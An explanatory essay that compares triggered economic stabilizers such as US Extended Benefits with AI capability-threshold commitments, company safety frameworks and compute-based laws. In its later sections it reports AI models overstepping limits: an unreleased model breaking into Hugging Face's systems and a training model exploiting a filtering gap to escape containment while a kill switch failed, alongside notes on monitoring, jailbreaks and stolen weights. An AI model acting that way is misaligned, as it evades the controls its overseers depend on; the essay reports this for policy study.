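# What the design of automatic economic stabilizers teaches about AI capability-threshold commitments

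## What is a trigger rule, and how does an AI capability threshold work as one?

An automatic stabilizer is a tax or spending rule that offsets a downturn or a boom without a new government decision. Unemployment insurance is a familiar example. When firms lay people off, more people qualify for benefits, so households receive public money as their wages stop. Some stabilizers contain an explicit trigger. The American Extended Benefits programme (EB), which Congress created in 1970, lengthens unemployment benefits in any state where unemployment crosses set thresholds.

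Companies that build advanced AI have written similar rules since 2023. An AI capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires specified safeguards or other action. For example, a company may promise that once a model can coach an amateur through making a biological weapon, it will not give anyone outside the company access to the model without filters that block such coaching. Legislators in the European Union and California have also set thresholds, but theirs are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do.

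In both fields, people choose the response in advance and use a measurement to decide when it takes effect. Economists have observed such rules for more than half a century and know a good deal about how they fall short: the response comes late, the measured quantity is a poor guide, help starts and stops abruptly, or a legislature sets the rule aside. AI developers have about three years of experience with them. Hardly anyone has compared the two fields directly, so applying an economic finding to AI nearly always requires an inference, which is weaker than the finding itself.

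### Stabilizers with and without a trigger

GAO's *Economic Downturns* (2025) defines an automatic stabilizer as any mechanism in the federal budget that changes spending or tax bills as economic conditions change, without direct intervention by policymakers. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for the US Congress.) These mechanisms work in both directions, so when jobs return, fewer people qualify for benefits and tax bills rise.

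An income tax automatically cushions a loss of income. Under a flat tax of 25 per cent, a household that loses $1,000 of income owes $250 less, so its spending power falls by only $750. No official has to know that the household lost the money or that the country is in recession.

Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*, report a distinction that the economist Olivier Blanchard drew the same year. Truly automatic stabilizers, such as the income tax, adjust continuously as people's incomes and jobs change. Blanchard calls other stabilizers "quasi-automatic" because they start only when a change in some observable quantity triggers them. EB is quasi-automatic. Somebody has to count the people drawing benefits, compare the count with a threshold in the statute, and declare that the longer benefits have begun.

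Let x be the severity of a downturn and R the government's response. A truly automatic stabilizer behaves roughly like R = k·x, where k is a constant. Under a simple trigger rule, R is 0 while x is below some line c and jumps to a fixed amount once x reaches c. The continuous version needs no official estimate of x, because the adjustment happens separately through each household's tax return. The trigger rule does need an estimate, and an error of a tenth of a point can switch the entire response on or off when x is close to c, though the same error is harmless when x is far from c.

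The general case for automatic stabilizers applies only partly to trigger rules. Dynan and Elmendorf see the key advantage of automatic stabilizers as their continuous adjustment in timing and size, whereas politicians act in discrete steps at distinct times. A rule with one threshold and one fixed response still acts in a discrete step. It has the real advantage of not waiting for a vote, but it adjusts smoothly only if its designers also vary the size of the response. Most new stabilizers would nonetheless have to be triggered ones because, as Dynan and Elmendorf point out, existing taxes and benefits serve other purposes, and a government cannot enlarge their stabilizing effect without disturbing those purposes.

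AI thresholds belong with the quasi-automatic rules, though this classification is an inference, since Blanchard was writing about fiscal policy. Safeguards don't grow by themselves as a model becomes more able. Somebody has to test the model, compare the result with a threshold, and act. The nearest thing to an income tax in AI safety is probably routine monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system in which classifiers sample every token, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20 per cent in extra computing, which rises and falls with use without a committee having to meet. But a threshold still determines which models get the monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)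 on models at or above a level it calls Sol. The monitoring was not running on the unreleased model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

### If-then commitments

The AI version of a trigger rule is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it the next year in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Such a commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", and the developer also commits to delaying release or further development until the protections are ready. A company can adopt an if-then commitment voluntarily, and a regulator could in principle enforce one.

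Karnofsky's worked example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is the capability that triggers the duty, which he calls a tripwire. Here, the model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy.

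Each half addresses a known weakness. Users can often "jailbreak" a model, which means finding a pattern of dialogue that gets it to break its rules. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that taught the model to refuse, so a filter on the public product gives little protection once the weights are stolen.

Part of the attraction is political, because someone who expects the dangerous capability next year can sign the same text as someone who expects it never to arrive. The sceptic believes the commitment will require little beyond some testing. Stabilizers have a similar appeal because legislators who disagree about the next recession can still agree on what should happen if it comes. Karnofsky also expected the commitments to help with planning, since a company that predicts when it will reach the tripwire can work out how many security engineers to hire before then.

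It is hard to know when a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody will run that experiment. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins, or have human experts play the part of a future model and build quicker tests from the transcripts. The most common tests in 2024 were simpler sets of questions on chemistry and biology. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a poor score is fair evidence that the danger is absent, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it is present. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore allows for a buffer, so that in practice the trigger for the "then" is a test result suggesting that the capability is near.

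By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write similar ones. The early frameworks differed in how much they fixed in advance. OpenAI's barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and further development of any that still scored above "high". Google DeepMind's listed dangerous capabilities and possible protections but put off deciding which protections each capability would require.

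### Capability, compute and risk

An AI "threshold" can refer to any of three different measurements. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which lawmakers often use as a stand-in for capability. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, such as a maximum yearly probability that a model contributes to an event with more than a thousand deaths.

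Compute is by far the easiest of these to measure. For a standard design, engineers estimate training operations as about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, but can't predict nearly as confidently what the finished model will be able to do.

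People ultimately care about risk, but it is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the safeguards, who is trying to bypass them, and what other developers have already released. No company framework described here has a purely numerical risk threshold. Instead, the companies use a capability to decide when a duty starts and a standard of risk to decide what would satisfy it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) moved further in the same direction. Earlier versions attached lists of required controls, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to future levels of capability. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

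This is a large change for a trigger rule. The "Y" in Karnofsky's formula began as a set of protections that an outsider could check, and it is now a judgement about whether protections are sufficient. A comparable unemployment law would require the government, once the rate passed 5 per cent, to spend whatever it considered enough to keep hardship acceptable. The trigger would still be precise, but voters would find it much harder to tell whether the government had kept its word.

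### The six parts of a trigger rule

Any trigger rule has six parts. The indicator is the measured quantity, such as an unemployment rate or a test score, and the line is the value it is compared against. The on-trigger is the full condition that starts the response. It usually includes requirements beyond crossing the line, such as how long the indicator must stay above it or who must certify that it did. The response is the action that follows, and the off-trigger is the condition that ends it. The override is any act that suspends, weakens, redefines or repeals the rule so that the response does not follow. Some rules allow for this through an escape clause. If a rule has no such clause, whoever wrote it can usually rewrite it.

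Dynan and Elmendorf list the crucial choices in designing a new stabilizer: which taxes and spending should adjust, what should trigger the adjustment, and how large it should be. A short list like this can easily omit how the adjustment ends and how it can be overridden. Both have their own rows in the comparison of EB with Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D), because the two rules differ most there.

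| Part | Extended Benefits, basic version | Anthropic's automated-R&D threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of a state's insured workforce drawing unemployment benefits | Pace of improvement in AI capabilities, or a model's ability to replace Anthropic's research staff |
| Line | 5 per cent, and 120 per cent of the average for the same weeks of the two previous years | Double the pace without significant help from AI, or full replacement at competitive cost |
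| On-trigger | The 13-week average meets both tests | Anthropic determines that a model could replace the staff, or that it observes or expects the doubling, with automation plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration likely |
| Response | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits | Security, monitoring and alignment work; outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay only under conditions about competitors |
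| Off-trigger | The average fails either test, after a minimum of 13 weeks | None for the threshold; one kind of delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Override | Congress amends the statute | Anthropic's board amends the policy, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Anthropic defines "double the pace" as two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the doubled pace is an 81-fold gain in a year, not 18-fold. If g is the normal yearly factor, the threshold is g². Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily reach it, since twice the input does not guarantee twice the progress.

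The baseline is also complicated. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. In July 2026 the company settled a staff debate by deciding that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it far faster than it would otherwise have been. Its reason is that the rule is meant to catch the onset of self-reinforcing acceleration. The company concedes in the policy's changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". EB's arithmetic is crude by comparison, and a state official can do it from a table of weekly claims.

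Both columns can be judged by four principles in the GAO report, which draws on a literature review and interviews with 21 experts. It says effective stabilizers are timely, temporary, targeted and predictable. A timely stabilizer delivers stimulus when need is greatest. A temporary one phases out gradually, ends as the economy recovers, and has little long-term effect on the deficit. A targeted one takes account of economic impact, reaches the whole eligible population, and matches aid to how badly each state or locality has suffered. A predictable one is in place before a crisis. GAO adds that a well-designed trigger can avoid the delays of discretionary action, but that designing one is hard, partly because nobody can assess the economy accurately in real time.

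GAO wrote its principles only for fiscal policy, and they apply unevenly to AI. Timeliness applies well enough, because safeguards have to be working before a dangerous model reaches users or thieves. So does targeting, if it means that protections restrict the dangerous ability and leave ordinary uses alone. Current AI commitments are weakest on predictability, as their developers acknowledge. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a threshold has been crossed, or on what protections will then be necessary. "Temporary" hardly applies, because recessions end, while a capability that exists this year will exist next year, probably in more hands. That may be why the off-trigger cell in the AI column is nearly empty. But safeguards have drawbacks too, and if a threshold were set in the wrong place, those drawbacks would persist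 because no rule would allow the safeguards to be removed.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The most important thresholds for frontier AI are in three company frameworks and two laws. The table gives the dates of the company frameworks because they change often. Anthropic's policy, for example, has gone through nine versions since September 2023.

| Rule | Line | Who measures | What follows |
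|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Four thresholds: non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated R&D | Anthropic's staff assess; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Company plans for each threshold, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025; under revision since August 2026) | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | OpenAI's staff test; an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leaders decide | At High, sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well |
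| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning R&D and misalignment | Google DeepMind, through early-warning tests | Security and deployment measures, with a safety review before launch |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The provider, which must notify the European Commission | Model testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
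| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | Transparency and incident reports; for the larger firms, a published safety framework |

Anthropic's policy needs the most careful reading because the meaning of its thresholds has changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now lists in separate columns what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry column on its own.

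The gap between the company and industry columns varies by row. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025, and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. The novel-weapons row covers models that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Here the company extends ASL-3 protections to more uses, while the industry standard is security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers. For automated R&D, the industry standard is stricter still, with protection against theft by top-tier states and controls that even the company's own chief executive could not get around.

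Anthropic has now declared that line crossed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the declaration to an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026, in which the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in the documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the prospectus is about a trend and the documentation is about a single model.

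Anthropic's firmest duties at the automated-R&D threshold, however, apply to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses it. They include a full outside review whenever a risk report on such a model omits so much that a public reader could not judge its conclusions. Under the rule, it is unclear whether those duties have started if the trend has met the threshold but no existing model has. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

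The policy requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations, so crossing a threshold has not led to an unconditional delay. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, and it must match them before going on. The company warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In any other situation it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision to the company, as it would be without a rule.

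Anthropic does the measuring. Outsiders now observe it more closely than they used to, but they don't decide whether the threshold is met. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to an unredacted copy of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have nearly as much access as an employee.

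OpenAI's framework has also been tested. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence of Critical cybersecurity capability in a coming model, Astra. The company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and, Constantin reported, put its largest training run on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human guidance. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with strengthened protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

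Crossing the framework's highest threshold, Critical, led to a short pause, stronger safeguards, and then a release. This is consistent with the framework's text, which requires sufficient safeguards during development at that level but does not forbid continuing. The version Karnofsky described in 2024 sounds stricter because it barred further development of models that scored above "high". But it scored models after safeguards were applied, so Astra might have passed under that version too.

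OpenAI has said that its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce them before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced such safety cases, along with a review at each step from research to staff use to public release. These reviews happen whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold, so OpenAI's practice now relies less on triggers than its framework does.

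Google DeepMind's framework has become more specific since Karnofsky criticised it for not specifying the protections. Later versions recommend a level of security for each critical capability level, and the third version, published in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the critical capability levels for machine-learning R&D, so the response for those models no longer depends on a public launch.

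The two laws count computation, which avoids the problem of testing. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, which is close to an off-trigger. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold.

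California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher than the European one, so the hypothetical model of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the European threshold. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold after that run ends.

SB 53 also connects the two sorts of threshold. A developer above both the compute and the revenue lines must write, publish and follow a catastrophic risk framework that explains which capability thresholds it uses and how it assesses them. The state thus uses easily checked numbers to decide which companies must have capability thresholds, and lets those companies choose the thresholds. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable, though not necessarily every published one. In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling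 Policy, Anthropic explains that where laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, it addresses those requirements in separate compliance frameworks.

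## Have automatic triggers done better than decisions made at the time?

People write trigger rules because they expect whoever decides in the moment to act too late or do too little. American unemployment insurance offers a way to check this, because it has used both automatic triggers and decisions made at the time for half a century. Extended Benefits starts by formula, and Congress has also passed a temporary extension in every recession. During and after the Great Recession of 2007–09, the temporary programme paid out nearly eight times as much as Extended Benefits. Economists disagree about whether a better formula would have done better than Congress.

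### The Extended Benefits formula

Most states pay regular unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. EB adds 13 or 20 weeks for people who have used those up. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) traces every version of the EB rules since 1970. The current rules use two measures of unemployment. The insured rate covers only people drawing benefits, so a state can calculate it from its own claims. The total rate comes from a monthly federal survey and includes unemployed people who aren't drawing benefits.

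Every state must apply the insured test, which has had its present form since 1982. Let I(t) be the average insured rate over the 13 weeks up to week t. The longer benefits start when both of these hold:

- I(t) ≥ 5 per cent
- I(t) ÷ ½[I(t − 52) + I(t − 104)] ≥ 1.2

The second condition, the look-back, compares the current average with the averages one and two years earlier, so that the programme responds to unemployment that is both high and rising.

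A state may also adopt looser tests. One adds 13 weeks whenever the insured average reaches 6 per cent, with no look-back. Another adds 13 weeks when the three-month average of the total rate is at least 6.5 per cent and at least 110 per cent of its level in the same months of either of the two previous years. A state that adopts this total-rate test pays 20 weeks instead of 13 if the average is at least 8 per cent and passes the same look-back. A state that meets two of the 13-week tests at once still pays only 13 weeks. Once triggered, the benefits stay on for at least 13 weeks, and they can't restart until at least 13 weeks after every test has lapsed and they have ended.

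The figures below are for an invented state in a long recession. Its insured unemployment rate never reaches 6 per cent, so only the compulsory test and the total-rate option matter.

| | Insured rate | Ratio to average of two previous years | Total rate | Higher of its ratios to the two previous years | Added weeks, compulsory test only | Added weeks with total-rate option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
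| Spring, year 1 | 4.4% | 1.31 | 6.9% | 1.41 | 0 | 13 |
| Autumn, year 1 | 5.4% | 1.50 | 8.3% | 1.66 | 13 | 20 |
| Autumn, year 2 | 5.5% | 1.18 | 8.4% | 1.50 | 0 | 20 |
| Autumn, year 3 | 5.3% | 0.97 | 8.2% | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

In the first autumn, the insured rate had been 3.9 per cent a year earlier and 3.3 per cent the year before that. Their average is 3.6, and 5.4 ÷ 3.6 is 1.5, so the state passes easily. A year later the comparison figures are 5.4 and 3.9, which average 4.65. Now 5.5 ÷ 4.65 is only 1.18, and under the compulsory test the state loses its extra weeks even though a slightly larger share of its insured workforce is drawing benefits. The total-rate option keeps them going for another year because it accepts a comparison with either previous year. By the third autumn both comparison years are as bad as the present, so every test fails with total unemployment at 8.2 per cent.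 (Congress temporarily lengthened the look-back after the Great Recession for this reason.)

### Why it rarely fires

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber write in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that EB rarely triggers because the compulsory test is strict and most states have declined the option that would do most to loosen it. They add that even 20 weeks of EB may be too little in a severe recession. The insured unemployment rate is also a weak trigger because since 1982 it has left out people on EB or other federal extensions, so it can fall simply because people have run out of regular benefits.

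The 6 per cent option has been fairly popular, with between 36 and 39 states using it since 1976. By contrast, only seven states had adopted the total-rate option by the end of 1993, the year Congress created it, and only 11 had it in 2007. The federal government normally pays half the cost of EB and the state pays the rest. When Congress raised the federal share to 100 per cent in 2009, adoption of the total-rate option rose sharply. It fell sharply in early 2014, rose during COVID and then fell again. Acosta and colleagues examined 202 changes that states made to their options between 1981 and 2022 and attributed 85 per cent of them to changes in federal funding. Some states had written laws that turned the option on only while the federal government paid the full cost.

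Cost wasn't the only reason states declined the option, because 12 still did so in 2012, when it would have cost their budgets nothing. Ten of the 12 had given Barack Obama a below-median share of their vote in 2008. Acosta and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that state governments differ over whether longer benefits help or harm the economy. Another explanation for some states is that they didn't expect the option to turn their benefits on, as five of ten states without it said in a survey described by Congdon and Vroman (2021) in *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*.

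Some evidence supports a state's worry about the economic effects. Acosta and colleagues compared states that met the same tests but had adopted different options, so the difference in benefits came more from the states' earlier choices than from their economies. Where people could already draw benefits for less than 60 weeks, adding 13 weeks raised the unemployment rate by 0.28 percentage points. Where benefits were already very long, as in the Great Recession, the effect was close to zero. The comparison assumes that states did not adopt options because they expected local unemployment to change direction, and the researchers found no significant sign that they had.

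A trigger that stays off also does harm. Congdon and Vroman cite research finding that poverty rose by 13 percentage points among families whose benefits ran out. Another study they cite estimated that the benefit extensions of 2008–13 prevented about 1.3 million foreclosures.

Congress has filled the gap each time by passing a temporary extension. It did so five times in the 40 years that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues consider, adding between 6 and 53 weeks of benefits. The extension that began in 2008 paid out $230 billion by the time it ended in 2013, while EB paid out $29.5 billion over the same years.

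Even the $29.5 billion depended a good deal on decisions made at the time, because the nominally automatic programme needed an act of Congress in the middle of the recession. EB reached 42 of the country's 53 unemployment programmes between 2008 and 2012, but 26 states and the District of Columbia had added the total-rate option in response to the 2009 funding. One analysis that Congdon and Vroman report attributes more than two-thirds of all first EB payments in those years to these late adoptions.

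AI developers are in much the same position as the states, because they choose their own capability thresholds and pay for whatever those thresholds require. If the EB record is a guide, they will tend to avoid triggers that fire early unless someone else shares the cost. But this analogy rests on one programme, and cost is not the only motive, since 12 states refused money that would have cost them nothing.

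### Could a better formula have fixed it?

Wenger and Walters (2006), in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, asked whether the problem was EB's particular tests or triggers in general. They assembled weekly claims and unemployment data from 1970 to 2005 and simulated how different triggers would have behaved. They concluded that the existing triggers fail as a way of extending benefits, and that minor adjustments would probably not fix them. So the obvious reform, lowering a threshold by half a point, is unlikely to be enough.

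They also designed replacement triggers, called "fix point" triggers, which outperformed every trigger that Congress had legislated, and other common proposals, on timeliness, breadth and duration. This is good evidence that EB's poor record comes partly from bad design. But the study compares triggers only with one another, so even the best one could do worse than a legislature that waits to see how bad the recession gets.

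Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared 18 rules for extending unemployment benefits with what Congress did from 2001 to 2015, a period that includes two recessions and their aftermaths. They applied the rules to a simulation of each state's population, which ran week by week from 1996 to 2019. Each simulated person was employed, temporarily laid off, otherwise eligible for benefits, unemployed but ineligible, or outside the labour force, and people moved between these conditions at rates that matched the national flows in official statistics.

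The 18 rules combined three design choices. The main one was the schedule of extra weeks:

| Schedule | State unemployment rate and extra weeks |
|---|---|
| One tier | 26 weeks above 6.5% |
| Three tiers | 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5%, 52 at 8.5% |
| Four tiers | As above, plus 13 weeks at 5.5% |

Each schedule came with or without an early trigger, the Sahm rule, which fires when national unemployment has risen by half a percentage point. Here it gave everyone 26 or 52 extra weeks of benefits for six months. Each rule also either cut people off when their state's unemployment rate fell below the threshold or let them keep the weeks they had already qualified for.

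The economists scored the rules on coverage and targeting. Coverage is the share of people exhausting their regular benefits who would have received more. Targeting is how weak the labour market was when they received them, measured by the unemployment rate and the number of vacancies per unemployed person. The benefits Congress approved covered about as many people as the four-tier schedule without the early trigger, or the three-tier schedule with a 26-week early trigger. For the same total cost, Congress's benefits went out when jobs were scarcer. Adding the early trigger did not improve targeting under any schedule, since it can fire while unemployment is still low.

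This result is awkward for anyone who favours triggers, and Chodorow-Reich and colleagues acknowledge that it may look surprising. It depends a lot on how extensions are judged. If the test is whether they pay when unemployment is highest, a rule that starts early will nearly always do worse, even if early payments would have prevented some of the later job losses. The simulation could not have measured that benefit, because it took the path of the economy as given. Its coverage figures also leave out any effect of longer benefits on how people look for work.

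The help was also more erratic than the 15-year averages show. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. The programme that began in 2008 needed 11 laws to keep it going, and Congdon and Vroman count three breaks in 2010 alone, the longest lasting seven weeks. States could pay people for the missing weeks afterwards, but many claimants had stopped filing and had to apply again. Congress also ended the programme abruptly, in January 2014. Unemployed people could not have planned around any of this, but with a published formula they would at least have known what to expect.

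Chodorow-Reich and colleagues warn that Congress's past behaviour does not guarantee what it will do next time, so they don't conclude that it should carry on as before. They also found that automating the extensions would cost almost nothing extra compared with what Congress habitually spends. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, instead compares the new rule with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions. A permanent trigger therefore looks expensive even if it only replaces money that Congress would have spent anyway.

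### A rule in place of stimulus

Dynan and Elmendorf asked what would have happened in the last two recessions if Congress had passed no stimulus and an automatic rule had sent money to households instead. The rule is triggered when the national unemployment rate is half a percentage point higher than it was three months earlier. Payments begin two months after the trigger month, to allow time to publish the figures and send the money. They stop once the rate is below 5 per cent, with the same two-month delay.

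The size of the payment depends on how far unemployment has risen, unlike EB's fixed blocks of weeks. The government pays out 1 per cent of GDP for each percentage point of unemployment above its pre-recession level. By a standard rule of thumb, an extra point of unemployment goes with a 2 per cent loss of output, so the payments equal about half of the lost output.

Dynan and Elmendorf started with what actually happened, subtracted the estimated effect of the stimulus Congress passed, and added the estimated effect of their rule. They assumed that a dollar sent to households normally raises output by 83 cents in total, but by only 49 cents at the height of social distancing in spring 2020. They also assumed that extra demand does not raise inflation while the economy is below its potential, but raises it steeply once output is more than 1 per cent above potential, and that the Federal Reserve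 would not have changed its policy in response.

The payments would have started in July 2008 and continued past the middle of 2015. Unemployment would have been about half a point lower at the end of 2009, 2010 and 2011, and inflation would have been no higher. After 2020, the rule would have led to much less spending than Congress's decisions did. Unemployment would have fallen more slowly, and inflation would have stayed below 4 per cent. The table shows the results under the main assumptions and two alternatives. In the first alternative, each dollar of stimulus has half the assumed effect on demand. In the second, inflation rises only a tenth as steeply when the economy runs above its potential, and social distancing does not reduce that potential.

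| | Actual | Rule, main assumptions | Rule, weaker stimulus | Rule, flatter inflation response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, end of 2010 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Unemployment, end of 2021 | 4.2% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Core inflation, end of 2021 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Core inflation, end of 2022 | 5.2% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Cost, Great Recession | $1.3tn | $2.8tn | $3.3tn | $2.8tn |
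| Cost, COVID recession | $5.1tn | $1.9tn | $1.7tn | $2.2tn |

The gain after 2008 disappears if stimulus is weaker than Dynan and Elmendorf assume. Unemployment at the end of 2010 is then slightly higher under the rule than it actually was, at two and a half times the cost. Most of the gain in the main case comes from spending more than twice as much as Congress did, and a Congress willing to spend $2.8 trillion at the same pace could have had the same result. The rule's advantage is that it would have kept spending in 2012 and 2013, when most legislators had lost interest in stimulus.

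The inflation result calls for even more caution, because Dynan and Elmendorf chose the shape of their inflation response so that the stimulus would explain about half of the excess inflation in late 2021 and 2022. They had several reasons for this choice, including the surge in job vacancies, but it guaranteed that a smaller stimulus would produce much less inflation in their simulation. With a flatter response, most of the improvement disappears. They acknowledge this and describe their estimates as suggestive.

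Whatever assumptions are used, the rule would also have responded to COVID later than Congress did. Its first payments would have gone out in May 2020, and the large ones in June, after unemployment jumped in April. Congress passed the CARES Act, worth about $1.7 trillion, in March. Legislators could see that much of the economy was about to close, so they did not have to wait for the unemployment figures. General payments to households also would not have dealt with public health in 2020 or the mortgage market in 2008. Dynan and Elmendorf expect governments to keep making some decisions during crises even with a good stabilizer in place.

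The two simulations overlap on the Great Recession but evaluate different policies there, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Congress seems to have been fairly good at extending unemployment benefits when jobs were scarce, but much worse at keeping general stimulus going for long enough. Neither simulation supports a broad claim that rules work better than decisions made at the time. If anything, rules work best for familiar problems that outlast political attention, while decisions work best when the danger arrives before the rule's indicator moves.

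### OpenAI's two pauses

No one could run a simulation like these for AI, because there is no 35-year series of capability scores and there are too few responses to compare. The closest thing to a record of decisions made at the time is two pauses at OpenAI in 2026, and a preset threshold played some part in the first.

OpenAI gave two reasons for that pause. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed the work in stages. On 7 August it determined that another model, Astra, might have crossed the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. SiliconANGLE presented the pause as a response only to the Astra finding. For a model at that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further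 development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework sets no length for the halt, so OpenAI chose the two weeks itself.

The pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. Besides the largest planned run, many other Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI had begun to isolate untrusted code more strictly, cut risky workloads off from the internet, and test its defences continuously. It wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

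One of the changes was a trigger rule. Staff who receive an alert from the new monitoring system have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). So a pause that rested partly on judgement led to a fairly strict rule. Unlike a capability threshold, the rule depends on what a model is doing rather than what it could do.

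The second pause began with an event that no capability threshold covered. On 20 September, a research model in training was doing a search task on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the domain-name filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) added that a kill switch had failed.

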